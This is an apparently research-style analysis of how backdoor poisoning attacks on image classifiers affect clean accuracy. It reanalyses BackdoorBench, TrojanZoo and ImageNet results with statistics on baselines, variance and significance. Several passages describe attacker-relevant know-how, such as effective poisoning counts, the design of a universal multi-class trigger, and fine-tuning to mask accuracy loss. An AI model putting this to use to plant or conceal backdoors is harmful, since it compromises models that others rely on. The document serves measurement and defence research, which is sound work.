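| Poisoning ratio | Altered images | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.29 (1.2%) | 0.10 (56.1%) | 0.01 (1.6%) |
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.14 (50.1%) | 0.22 (93.3%) | 0.49 (35.7%) |
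| 1% | 500 | 0.76 (74.7%) | 0.14 (94.9%) | 0.47 (73.4%) |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1.26 (88.7%) | 0.23 (99.6%) | 0.63 (94.9%) |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2.58 (95.0%) | 0.43 (99.9%) | 1.02 (97.9%) |

BadNets lowers clean accuracy by less than one point at the three lowest poisoning ratios, but its attack success rate there is at most 75%. When the success rate reaches 95%, the loss is 2.58 points. The blended attack reaches 93% with 250 altered images and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.2 points. A reported loss of less than one point therefore means little without the same model's attack success rate.

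The comparison also helps separate two possible causes of the BadNets drop, the loss of clean training pictures and the visibility of the trigger. In the 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues describe the usual procedure as picking clean pictures at random from the dataset and turning them into poisoned ones. If the altered pictures replace the originals, each of the three attacks removes 5,000 clean pictures from training at the 10% ratio. The blended attack loses only 0.43 points, so the missing pictures probably explain no more than about half a point of the BadNets drop. The rest presumably depends on how easily the network can detect the trigger.

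Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The BadNets model is slightly more accurate at a 0.5% poisoning rate than at 0.1%, and the blended model is slightly more accurate at 1% than at 0.5%. There is no reason for extra poisoning to improve accuracy, so it seems chance alone can change the result by at least 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### Other convolutional networks

The supplement also has results for the other four networks on CIFAR-10. For a 10% ratio, the table gives the drop from each network's clean accuracy in the 2022 paper, with the attack success rate in brackets.

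| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3-Large | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.38% | 86.82% | 84.44% | 64.69% |
| BadNets | 2.02 (95.9%) | 2.49 (89.7%) | 1.99 (93.4%) | 7.21 (9.5%) |
| Blended | 1.21 (99.1%) | 0.45 (98.8%) | 1.01 (98.8%) | −0.42 (87.8%) |
| LC | 9.17 (97.5%) | 8.14 (78.1%) | 8.91 (98.7%) | 2.60 (1.6%) |
| SIG | 9.69 (99.8%) | 8.19 (98.7%) | 7.31 (98.7%) | 6.55 (99.7%) |
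| LF | 2.44 (93.9%) | 2.50 (91.7%) | 1.71 (96.6%) | 7.74 (80.1%) |
| SSBA | 1.90 (91.9%) | 2.64 (84.1%) | 2.60 (85.1%) | 8.93 (24.4%) |
| Input-aware | 13.69 (94.6%) | 2.36 (94.4%) | 7.09 (89.2%) | −5.32 (95.0%) |
| WaNet | 2.95 (88.9%) | 2.21 (73.8%) | 6.44 (70.9%) | −7.04 (7.9%) |

On the first three networks, the blended attack on DenseNet-161 is the only one of the 24 results where clean accuracy drops by less than one point. Excluding LC and SIG, most of the other drops are between one and three points. The blended attack causes the smallest drop on all three networks, as it does on PreAct-ResNet18.

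The EfficientNet-B3 column is almost useless for measuring how a backdoor affects clean accuracy. The clean network scores only 64.69%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to training from scratch without extra techniques. BadNets and WaNet both failed to plant a backdoor in it, yet accuracy fell 7.21 points with BadNets and rose 7.04 with WaNet. Changes that large without a working backdoor must come mostly from the training.

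WaNet at a 5% ratio on VGG-19 shows a milder form of the same problem. The attack succeeded only 3.96% of the time, but the network still scored 2.13 points below its clean baseline.

The largest drop on the first three networks, 13.69 points for the input-aware attack on VGG-19, is probably a bad run. In a separate test of how sensitive the attacks are to their settings, Wu and colleagues trained VGG-19 with the same attack at its standard setting and got 88.48% instead of 77.69%, which would make the drop 2.90 points. They don't state the poisoning ratio for that test, but it is presumably also 10%, because the test's result for BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18 is identical to the one at 10%. BadNets on VGG-19 also appears twice, at 89.36% and 88.75%. If these are repeats of the same experiment, even ordinary runs can differ by 0.6 points, more than half the margin in a one-point claim.

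### A vision transformer with a matched baseline

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Wu and colleagues took ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that others had trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned. For the data-poisoning attacks, they added the trigger to the small original pictures before enlarging them to the 224×224 pixels the transformer needs.

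This test is the benchmark's best evidence of how much accuracy drops, because Wu and colleagues also trained the transformer on clean CIFAR-10 with the same settings, where it scored 96.56%. The last column repeats the convolutional results for comparison.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Drop from 96.56 | Drop on PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 | 94.11 | 1.98 | 2.58 |
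| Blended | 96.47 | 99.72 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| LC | 86.87 | 99.84 | 9.69 | 9.31 |
| SIG | 87.01 | 92.60 | 9.55 | 9.42 |
| SSBA | 96.30 | 97.58 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Input-aware | 92.10 | 96.28 | 4.46 | 3.23 |

Two of the six attacks lower clean accuracy by less than one point. The blended attack causes the smallest drop, followed by SSBA, BadNets, input-aware and the two clean-label attacks. This order is the same as on PreAct-ResNet18, except that the two clean-label attacks swap places. The agreement makes it more likely that the convolutional results reflect real differences between the attacks, even though their baseline is less certain. It doesn't explain why the input-aware attack lowers accuracy as much as it does, since its training may differ from the clean model's in the same way on both networks.

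The blended attack and SSBA reduced clean accuracy less on the transformer than on PreAct-ResNet18. The transformer had already learned from more than a million ImageNet pictures, so it probably depends less on the clean CIFAR-10 pictures that poisoning removes. The BadNets drop shrank much less, from 2.58 points on PreAct-ResNet18 to 1.98 on the transformer. Because the transformer starts from a lower error rate, its smaller drop means 58% more mistakes, compared with 42% more on PreAct-ResNet18.

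The two smallest drops could well be zero. Wu and colleagues also trained the transformer with anti-backdoor learning, a defence that tries to pick out poisoned pictures early in training and make the network unlearn them. It failed against the blended attack, whose trigger still worked on 99.81% of pictures. But clean accuracy was 96.88%, 0.32 points above the clean model's. The defence changes the training procedure, so this isn't a repeat of the same run, but the gain is larger than the drop under SSBA.

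### Road signs and datasets with more classes

The sensitivity tests include GTSRB and give clean accuracies for BadNets and the input-aware attack. These results use the standard trigger settings and, presumably, a 10% poisoning ratio.

| Network and attack | Clean baseline, 2022 (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets | 98.46 | 97.56 | 0.90 | 94.84 |
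| PreAct-ResNet18, input-aware | 98.46 | 97.23 | 1.23 | 97.36 |
| VGG-19, BadNets | 95.84 | 96.14 | −0.30 | 94.52 |
| VGG-19, input-aware | 95.84 | 97.51 | −1.67 | 88.97 |

On PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets lowers clean accuracy by 0.90 points on the road-sign dataset GTSRB, about a third of the drop on CIFAR-10. But the clean network makes so few mistakes on GTSRB that this drop still raises the number of errors by 58%, from about 194 to 308 in 12,630 test images.

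The input-aware attack lowers clean accuracy by 1.23 points against the 2022 baseline, but by only 0.88 against the 2024 clean score of 98.11%. The drop also depends on the density of the mask that limits how much of the picture the trigger may cover, a setting the benchmark otherwise keeps fixed. With a mask three times as dense, clean accuracy was 98.26%, only 0.20 points below the 2022 baseline, and the attack still succeeded 97.24% of the time. The same change did not improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which stayed between 89.9% and 91.0% at every density. An attacker who tested a few masks on road signs could have reported a much smaller drop than the benchmark's standard setting gives.

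On VGG-19, both attacks appear to improve the network. The input-aware model beat the clean one at all five mask densities, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. A backdoor is unlikely to make a network better at reading road signs, so the clean VGG-19 was probably trained less well than it could have been, or differently from the backdoored models. BadNets models on this network scored from 94.35% to 96.17% as Wu and colleagues changed the patch size, with no steady trend, so a single comparison on VGG-19 can't resolve a difference of one point.

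For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the benchmark's papers print clean scores but show the results of individual attacks only in plots. The 2022 plots show accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100%, so a one-point drop is barely visible. Wu and colleagues publish the individual numbers on the project's online leaderboard. The printed clean scores also show how much the baseline for one architecture can change between two versions of the benchmark.

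| Dataset (PreAct-ResNet18) | Clean accuracy, 2022 (%) | Clean accuracy, 2024 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.90 | 93.65 | −0.25 |
| GTSRB | 98.46 | 98.11 | −0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.51 | 70.97 | +0.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.28 | 57.81 | +0.53 |

On Tiny ImageNet, any drop changes by half a point depending on which of the two clean scores is used. Comparing an attack across datasets is also difficult because trigger sizes differ. Wu and colleagues found that, at a 5% ratio, BadNets worked less well on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 but recovered on Tiny ImageNet, which they attributed to the larger patch there.

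### How TrojanZoo's drops differ

TrojanZoo, a platform described by Pang and colleagues in 2020, covers 12 attacks. It shares BadNets and the attack of Chen and colleagues with BackdoorBench, and both platforms include a clean-label attack. They implement some shared attacks differently. In TrojanZoo, the attack of Chen and colleagues puts its pattern at a random position in each training picture, while in BackdoorBench the cartoon covers the whole picture.

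The three-point limit that Pang and colleagues set on the accuracy drop in TrojanZoo matters more for a comparison. In BackdoorBench, LC, SIG and the input-aware attack all lose more than three points on PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning ratio. Under TrojanZoo's rule, results like these would have counted as unfinished attacks, and the attacker would have had to adjust them. All eight of BackdoorBench's results at 5% would have passed. TrojanZoo's small drops therefore show that attacks can work within the three-point limit, but not how often they would exceed it if it weren't enforced.

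The two platforms also train their backdoored models differently. BackdoorBench trains its convolutional networks from scratch on poisoned data. In TrojanZoo, the basic form of BadNets takes a trained clean model and trains it further on images containing the trigger, which probably makes it easier to keep the original accuracy. TrojanZoo defines the accuracy drop as the difference between two complete systems, one built on the clean model and one on the backdoored model. The user may have added a classifier and trained the system further for a different task, so the figure can include accuracy gained or lost during that extra training.

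One of TrojanZoo's attacks has no real counterpart among BackdoorBench's eight. It leaves the clean network's weights unchanged and attaches a small module that overrides the network's answer when it detects the trigger. Clean accuracy then falls only if the module wrongly detects the trigger in an ordinary picture. This is close to the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues imagined in 2017, and it shows that a backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost intact if the attacker can change the architecture. However, a user who checks the architecture could notice the added module.

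### Later versions of the benchmark

The 2024 extension raised the number of implemented attacks from 8 to 20 and the number of defences from 9 to 32. Wu and colleagues dropped EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161 from the main evaluation and added the vision transformer and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network. They also gave VGG-19 batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a similar scale during training. Adding it seems to have fixed the weak baseline on road signs, since the clean VGG-19 now scores 98.01% on GTSRB, 2.17 points more than in 2022. The input-aware model that seemed to gain 1.67 points in 2022 would be half a point below this newer baseline, although the two networks have different architectures.

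Wu and colleagues published the journal version in August 2025. It reports the same total of 11,492 combinations of attack and defence as the 2024 paper, so they probably did not measure the drops in clean accuracy again.

Readers can make some of the missing comparisons themselves. The BackdoorBench code repository links to the backdoored models, their poisoned training and test data, and a set of clean models. Running a clean and a backdoored model on the same test pictures would measure the drop in accuracy directly and show which classes lost accuracy. The clean model may not be a matched baseline, though, so anyone doing this should first check that both models had the same training schedule.

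## Checking whether the backdoor caused the difference

A backdoored classifier can score lower than a clean one because of its backdoor, because the two networks were trained differently, or because of chance in the starting weights or test images. Checking the baseline, the training schedule, the variation between runs, the sampling error and the attack success rate helps to separate these causes. In BackdoorBench, these checks suggest that most of the accuracy lost under the input-aware attack and WaNet comes from how those networks were trained, not from their backdoors.

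### A matched baseline

Some studies take their clean scores from elsewhere, as Wu and colleagues did for ImageNet, using a public leaderboard. Training a clean model in the same study is better, but that model can also be a poor baseline. For their 2025 review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without an attack and under five attacks. The clean network scored 57.72%, while the averages for the attacked networks ranged from 63.77% to 65.15%, which would mean that every attack raised accuracy by at least six points.

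Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, worked on fewer than 1% of triggered images, so those networks had essentially no backdoor. They scored 64.21% and 64.25% on clean images, and a sound clean network would probably have scored about the same. BadNets scored about 0.9 points above 64.2%, the blended attack 0.1 below it and WaNet 0.5 below it.

### Training length and learning rate

The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights after each batch of images. Most schedules start with large steps and shrink them later. While the steps are large, training keeps overshooting good weights, and accuracy often rises noticeably once the rate falls. Two networks trained for the same number of passes can therefore differ in accuracy if the rate fell for only one of them.

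Six of the eight attacks in the 2022 BackdoorBench use a cosine schedule on CIFAR-10, which lowers the rate smoothly until it is close to zero:

learning rate after t passes = ½ × starting rate × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ total passes))

For the input-aware attack and WaNet, Wu and colleagues instead list a step schedule that cuts the classifier's learning rate after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes. Training lasts only 100 passes on CIFAR-10 and 50 on GTSRB, so the rate stays constant throughout training. The milestones seem to come from a much longer run.

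Wu and colleagues write that the listed settings reproduce their published results. But their released code lets a user override its configuration files on the command line, so a reader would need the training log to confirm which schedule a particular run followed.

The input-aware classifier may also have had less training. In Wu and colleagues' formula for the computation the attack requires, 25 of the 100 passes go to the trigger's mask, which leaves 75 for the classifier.

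### Variation between runs

Two training runs with identical settings end with different weights if they start from different random seeds. The backdoor literature contains few figures for this variation on CIFAR-10. The eight WaNet models that Nguyen and Tran trained in 2021 had a spread of 0.08 points, although each also had a different warp.

The BackdoorBench results allow another rough estimate. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the attacker alters only 50 of the 50,000 training images, probably too few to affect clean accuracy much. The six attacks that share the cosine schedule are therefore close to six repeats of a clean run. The table gives their clean accuracy in percent and their standard deviation in percentage points, calculated from the 2022 results.

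| Network | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.55 | 93.89 | 93.73 | 0.13 |
| VGG-19 | 90.46 | 91.07 | 90.83 | 0.25 |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.46 | 87.01 | 86.68 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.03 | 84.42 | 84.22 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 54.96 | 66.63 | 61.44 | 4.97 |

All these runs nominally use seed 0, so they may understate the variation between seeds. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or 0.18 points on PreAct-ResNet18, so two equivalent runs would differ by more than about 0.36 points one time in twenty. When comparing single runs on this network, a one-point drop is therefore unlikely to be chance variation in training, but a 0.3-point drop could easily be. Averaging five runs on each side reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.08 points.

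For EfficientNet-B3, with a standard deviation of five points, a one-point difference would need about 190 runs with the backdoor and 190 without it to reach the usual 5% significance level. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the model's clean accuracy ranges from 55.76% to 71.73% depending on the attack.

EfficientNet-B3 trained with WaNet has high clean accuracy at every ratio. With 50 altered images, it reaches 75.14%, more than ten points above the clean model's 64.69%. The attack success rate is only 3.54%, so a working backdoor can't explain the gain. The WaNet training routine evidently suits this network much better than the standard one does, though on PreAct-ResNet18 it is associated with lower accuracy.

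### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pictures a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For accuracy p on n images:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 94% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.24 points. If the clean and backdoored models made unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be √2 times as large, about 0.34 points. The table repeats the calculation for the other test sets, using round accuracies close to published ones. Errors and margins are in percentage points.

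| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Standard error, one model | Standard error, difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 94% | 0.24 | 0.34 | ±0.66 |
| GTSRB | 12,630 | 98% | 0.12 | 0.18 | ±0.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 57% | 0.50 | 0.70 | ±1.37 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.29 | ±0.57 |

By this calculation, a one-point drop is clear on GTSRB, fairly clear on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and within the margin of error on Tiny ImageNet.

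The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because both models see the same test images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. McNemar's test makes use of this. It ignores every image that both models get right or both get wrong, and counts only the disagreements:

- b is the number of images that only the clean model labels correctly.
- c is the number that only the backdoored model labels correctly.

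The drop and its standard error, as fractions, are then:

drop = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The test divides b − c by √(b + c), and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a clean model scores 94.0% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and a backdoored one scores 93.1%. If b is the number of images only the clean model classifies correctly, and c is the number only the backdoored model does, then b − c is 90. If the models made mistakes independently, they would disagree in this way on about 1,207 images, but a real pair would probably disagree on far fewer. The counts of 500 and 300 below are illustrative.

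| Disagreements (b + c) | Standard error of the drop | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,207 | 0.35 points | 2.6 |
| 500 | 0.22 points | 4.0 |
| 300 | 0.17 points | 5.2 |

If two models disagree 40% as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference also falls on the other test sets, from 0.18 to 0.11 points on GTSRB and from 0.29 to 0.18 on ImageNet.

The choice of test can decide a close case. In BackdoorBench, the blended attack at a 10% poisoning ratio lowers PreAct-ResNet18's clean accuracy by 0.43 points, or 43 images. Treating the models as independent gives a z-score of about 1.25, well short of significance. Under McNemar's test, the drop would be significant if fewer than about 480 images were classified correctly by just one of the two models. The published accuracies don't show how many such images there are, but anyone can count them by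 running the models that Wu and colleagues have put online.

A significant McNemar result shows only that these two networks differ in accuracy. Two clean networks trained with different seeds might also differ significantly, so the test doesn't replace repeated runs.

### Whether the backdoor took

If the trigger doesn't work, a working backdoor can't have caused a drop in clean accuracy. With WaNet on PreAct-ResNet18 at poisoning ratios of 0.5% and 0.1%, the attack success rates are 1.12% and 0.78%, about what a clean network would produce by mistake. Clean accuracy still falls from 93.90% to 91.27% and 92.18%, drops of 2.63 and 1.72 points. At 5%, where the backdoor does work, the drop is 2.14 points. WaNet networks therefore lose about two points on this benchmark whether or not they contain a working backdoor.

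WaNet's extra training images can't explain this either. The benchmark adds two randomly warped images for each poisoned one, so at a 0.1% ratio only 150 of the 50,000 images are altered.

### What fine-tuning did to the missing accuracy

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a small dataset. Wu and colleagues tested it as a defence, hoping that training on clean images would remove the backdoor. They used clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, and went through them 100 times with a cosine schedule. That is as many images as in five passes through the full training set, but this time the learning rate falls to nearly zero.

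At a 5% poisoning ratio, the input-aware model on PreAct-ResNet18 has an attack success rate of 90.20% and a clean accuracy of 91.52%, which is 2.38 points below the clean model's 93.90%. Fine-tuning raises its clean accuracy to 93.12%, narrowing the gap to 0.78 points, but the attack success rate only falls to 89.34%.

The table shows the same comparison at every ratio. All figures are percentages, before and after fine-tuning.

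| Poisoning ratio | Input-aware, clean accuracy | Input-aware, attack success | WaNet, clean accuracy | WaNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.67 → 93.12 | 98.26 → 1.72 | 91.25 → 93.48 | 89.73 → 17.10 |
| 5% | 91.52 → 93.12 | 90.20 → 89.34 | 91.76 → 93.47 | 85.50 → 31.32 |
| 1% | 91.74 → 93.14 | 79.18 → 77.68 | 90.65 → 93.61 | 12.63 → 0.68 |
| 0.5% | 90.66 → 93.22 | 56.06 → 75.64 | 91.27 → 93.99 | 1.12 → 0.76 |
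| 0.1% | 91.94 → 93.05 | 47.32 → 56.61 | 92.18 → 93.49 | 0.78 → 0.74 |

Before fine-tuning, the input-aware scores don't follow the poisoning ratio. The network with 250 altered images does as badly as the one with 5,000. After fine-tuning, all five scores lie within 0.2 points of each other, and the backdoor survives at every ratio except 10%.

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy only for the two attacks whose learning rate, according to the listed settings, had never fallen. At a 5% ratio, it lowered clean accuracy for the other six by between 0.14 and 1.42 points. If fine-tuning improved any network, the gain would not be evidence about the learning rate, but these six losses make that unlikely.

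The backdoor may also have damaged the network, and fine-tuning may have repaired the damage. Even then, an attacker who controls training could fine-tune the model before releasing it, and the released model would show only the smaller drop in clean accuracy.

Part of the remaining 0.78-point gap may be real. A fairer baseline would be a clean network after the same fine-tuning. The nearest substitutes are the BadNets and SSBA networks whose backdoors failed at a 0.1% ratio, which scored 93.59% and 93.86% after fine-tuning. The input-aware model scores 0.47 to 0.74 points lower than these, more than run-to-run variation would normally produce. But the gap is just as wide with 50 altered images as with 2,500, so the classifier's shorter training may explain it better than the poisoning does.

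The result is even clearer on DenseNet-161. At a 1% ratio, fine-tuning raised the input-aware model's clean accuracy from 84.21% to 87.30%, above the clean model's 86.82%, and raised attack success from 66.37% to 86.13%. With the same network and ratio, fine-tuning lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy by about a point.

### Retraining under a common schedule

Fine-tuning can't settle the question for WaNet, because it removed most of the backdoor and restored the missing accuracy at the same time. Spectral Signatures, another defence in the benchmark, comes closer to a fair test. It discards training images that look unusual inside the network, then trains a new network from scratch on the rest. Wu and colleagues list the cosine schedule among their defence settings, so all eight attacks should get the same training.

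The defence mostly failed to remove the backdoors, so we can compare the clean accuracy of retrained models that still have them. At a 5% ratio, the retrained WaNet model had 91.47% clean accuracy with 83.84% attack success, and the input-aware model had 92.02% with 83.81%. Clean accuracy for the other six attacks was between 91.21% and 92.56%. All eight figures are below normal, presumably because the defence discards many clean images too, but WaNet and the input-aware attack no longer trail the rest. At a 10% ratio, both have higher clean accuracy than BadNets, the blended attack and SSBA, and their backdoors work about 90% of the time.

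The retraining test uses a fixed set of poisoned images, whereas the input-aware attack normally trains its trigger generator alongside the classifier. The test shows that the poisoned images do little harm to clean accuracy, but the joint training could still reduce it.

The vision transformer results support the same conclusion. Under the benchmark's standard training routine, the input-aware attack lowered clean accuracy from a matched baseline of 96.56% to 92.10%. Anti-backdoor learning, the defence that tries to unlearn suspicious images, trained the model by a different routine. It failed to remove the backdoor, and the attack success rate was 93.21%, but clean accuracy was 96.70%, so the whole 4.46-point drop disappeared.

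The cosine schedule can't explain why BadNets lowers clean accuracy so much more than the blended attack at a 10% poisoning ratio, because both attacks use it.

### Runs that went wrong

Some large drops come from a single failed training run. The input-aware attack's 77.69% clean accuracy on VGG-19 is a likely example, since the sensitivity test gave 88.48% with the same architecture, dataset and mask density. The poisoning ratio may have differed, though. On PreAct-ResNet18, the attack succeeded 89.22% of the time in the sensitivity test and 98.26% in the main results at a 10% poisoning ratio, so either the ratio was different or the attack's results vary between runs.

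The low score looks like an accident. The benchmark's nine other input-aware runs on VGG-19, which cover the other four ratios and five mask densities, all have clean accuracies between 88.48% and 89.52%. Fine-tuning lowered the bad run's clean accuracy further, to 74.74%, so an undecayed learning rate doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues report that VGG-19 averages 54.42% clean accuracy across four poisoning ratios under the blended attack, compared with 72.44% for the clean network. A single failed network could explain nearly all of this 18-point gap. If one of the four had collapsed to the chance level of 1%, the other three would average 72.2%.

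DenseNet-121 on handwritten digits fits the same pattern. Its average accuracy under WaNet is 76.78%, against 99.14% without an attack. One network at the chance level of 10% and three at 99.0% would average 76.75%. The individual runs would show whether this happened.

A collapse can't explain every large drop in those results. BadNets lowers the CIFAR-100 average by 8.35 points on ResNet-18 and 8.70 on DenseNet-121, but by only 0.64 on VGG-19, and it raises the vision transformer's average by 0.11. If one in four ResNet-18 networks had collapsed, the average would have fallen by much more than eight points. The 20% poisoning ratio may cause most of the drop, though it is unclear why VGG-19 would be largely unaffected. This can't be checked from the averages, which combine results for ratios from 0.5% to 20%.

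### Reporting habits in defence papers

Most of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although more of the recent ones do. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the attack or the defence caused a loss of clean accuracy. Many papers also omit the attack success rate before the defence, so it is unclear whether there was a working backdoor to remove.

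Abad and colleagues recommend repeating every experiment and reporting the average and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. They don't count how many of the 183 papers did so. In their own test, they ran BadNets on CIFAR-100 ten times with each defence, using ResNet-18 and a 0.5% ratio. Clean accuracy stayed stable under most defences, but attack success varied widely under more than half of them. This offers some reassurance about accuracy figures from single runs, but the test covered only one attack on one network at a low ratio.

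Computing time is probably the main reason for single runs. The review's 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and running each five times would have taken more than two years.

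## Results on ImageNet and its subsets

Few backdoor papers use the full ImageNet dataset, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the computing and memory it requires. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image, at the usual 224×224 pixels, is 49 times as large, so one pass through the data processes roughly 1,250 times as many pixels. The few results that can be compared with a usable clean model from the same study show a drop in clean accuracy near zero. BackdoorBench's apparent drop of 3.1 points comes from an unsuitable baseline.

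### Why the poisoning ratios are so low

When Wu and colleagues tested BadNets and the blended attack on ImageNet in 2022, they altered 0.1% of the training images, compared with up to 10% on CIFAR-10. That is about 1,280 ImageNet images, roughly as many as one of the dataset's 1,000 classes contains. All the altered images carry the target label, and Wu and colleagues didn't want them to greatly outnumber the genuine images of that class. At 10%, the target class would have about 1,300 genuine images and 128,000 altered ones.

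Adding one class's worth of poisoned images to the target class requires a 10% ratio on CIFAR-10, which removes a tenth of the clean images. On ImageNet, it removes only about one image per class, too few to affect accuracy noticeably. The target class accounts for 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so even if the network got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, compared with ten on CIFAR-10. To lower ImageNet accuracy by a full point, a backdoor would have to change the network's predictions across many classes.

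Even with only 0.1% of the training images altered, BadNets succeeded on 75.86% of triggered ImageNet images and the blended attack on 98.59%. On CIFAR-10, the same ratio meant altering just 50 images, and BadNets succeeded only 1.2% of the time. With 500 altered images, it succeeded 74.7% of the time, close to its ImageNet rate. The number of altered images seems to predict attack success better than the ratio does.

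### The 72.33% baseline

The backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks had clean accuracies of 69.21% with BadNets and 69.24% with the blended attack. Wu and colleagues compared these figures with a clean score of 72.33% from a public leaderboard and called the difference slight.

OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a copy of that leaderboard, has two entries at 72.33%. One is MobileViTv3, a small network of a different kind, and the other is a ResNet-18 trained with SAMix. Wu and colleagues very probably used the ResNet-18 entry, though they don't name it. No entry between 70% and 78% is a PreAct-ResNet18.

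SAMix raises a network's accuracy by training it on blended pairs of images, while a second network learns how best to blend them. *Boosting Discriminative Visual Representation Learning with Scenario-Agnostic Mixup* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that a ResNet-18 trained with SAMix reaches 72.33% accuracy after 300 passes through the data. Without blending, it reaches 71.83% after 300 passes and 70.04% after 100. OpenMixup's *Mixup ImageNet Benchmarks* lists the same two scores without blending, identical to the hundredth of a point, so they probably come from the same runs.

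Two papers on ImageNet backdoors also report clean-model accuracy. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, trained a clean ResNet-18 that scored 68.49%, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, report 69.71%. The table subtracts the average of the two BackdoorBench networks, about 69.22%, from each score.

| Clean ResNet-18 | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy (%) | Apparent drop (points) |
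|---|---|---|---|
| With SAMix, 2021 | 300 | 72.33 | 3.11 |
| Plain, 2021 | 300 | 71.83 | 2.61 |
| Plain, 2021 | 100 | 70.04 | 0.82 |
| Plain, 2026 | 90 | 69.71 | 0.49 |
| Plain, 2023 | up to 90 | 68.49 | −0.73 |

The clean accuracy of the same two networks is three points lower or nearly one point higher, depending on the baseline. Most of this difference comes from the length of training. It isn't clear which baseline is the closest match, because Wu and colleagues' list of training settings covers the other datasets but not ImageNet, and a PreAct-ResNet18 arranges its layers slightly differently from a ResNet-18.

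The last two rows show the risk of using a clean baseline from another paper. Both papers list the same optimizer, a starting learning rate of 0.1, and a tenfold cut every 30 passes, but the accuracies of their clean networks differ by 1.22 points. Early stopping in the 2023 paper may account for some of the difference.

The similarity of the BadNets and blended-attack results is another reason to doubt that the backdoors caused the three-point drop. The two attacks have very different triggers, and on CIFAR-10 at a 10% ratio their accuracy drops differed by more than two points. On ImageNet, their clean accuracies differ by 0.03 points, or 15 images out of 50,000. Two such different backdoors would be unlikely to lower accuracy by the same large amount. A cause common to both runs, such as a shorter training schedule than the baseline's, is a better explanation.

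These runs show that a network with a working backdoor can be about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, but we can't tell from them whether the drop is above or below one point.

### Clean baselines from the same study

Schneider and colleagues wanted a backdoor that could send an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a different trigger for each. Attacking every class separately would take far too many altered images. They therefore designed the triggers so that similar classes share parts of them:

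- They run sample images of each class through a clean, publicly available network and reduce its internal representation of them to 30 numbers.
- They turn each class's averages into a string of 30 bits, depending on whether each number is above or below the overall centre.
- They draw the string onto an image as a small black-and-white grid, or blend it faintly over the whole picture as coloured blocks.

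Similar classes have similar strings, so an altered image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others. In the main tests, the attacker replaces 2,000, 5,000 or 8,000 training images, or between two and eight per class. For comparison, other tests gave each class a random grid.

All figures in this table are percentages, and the clean network scored 68.49%.

| Trigger | 0.16% poisoned: clean accuracy (attack success) | 0.39% poisoned | 0.62% poisoned |
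|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, shared features | 68.94 (80.1) | 68.92 (95.5) | 68.91 (95.7) |
| Patch, random grid | 68.94 (0.1) | 68.89 (2.1) | 69.43 (100) |
| Blended, shared features | 68.51 (0.4) | 68.77 (74.9) | 69.78 (92.9) |
| Blended, random grid | 69.43 (0.1) | 68.66 (0.1) | 69.22 (0.1) |

All twelve poisoned networks had higher clean accuracy than the clean one, by between 0.02 and 1.29 points. The single clean run probably came out a little low. Even if poisoning made no difference, the clean network would come last of the thirteen about one time in thirteen.

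Six of the twelve networks have no working backdoor, so they can serve as extra baselines. (With 1,000 classes, guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time.) Their clean accuracy averages 68.94%, compared with 69.13% for the six with working backdoors. Given the spread within each group, the margin of error on the difference is about half a point, so an average drop of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. This is better evidence than comparing any single backdoored network with a baseline, although the two groups have different mixes of triggers and ratios.

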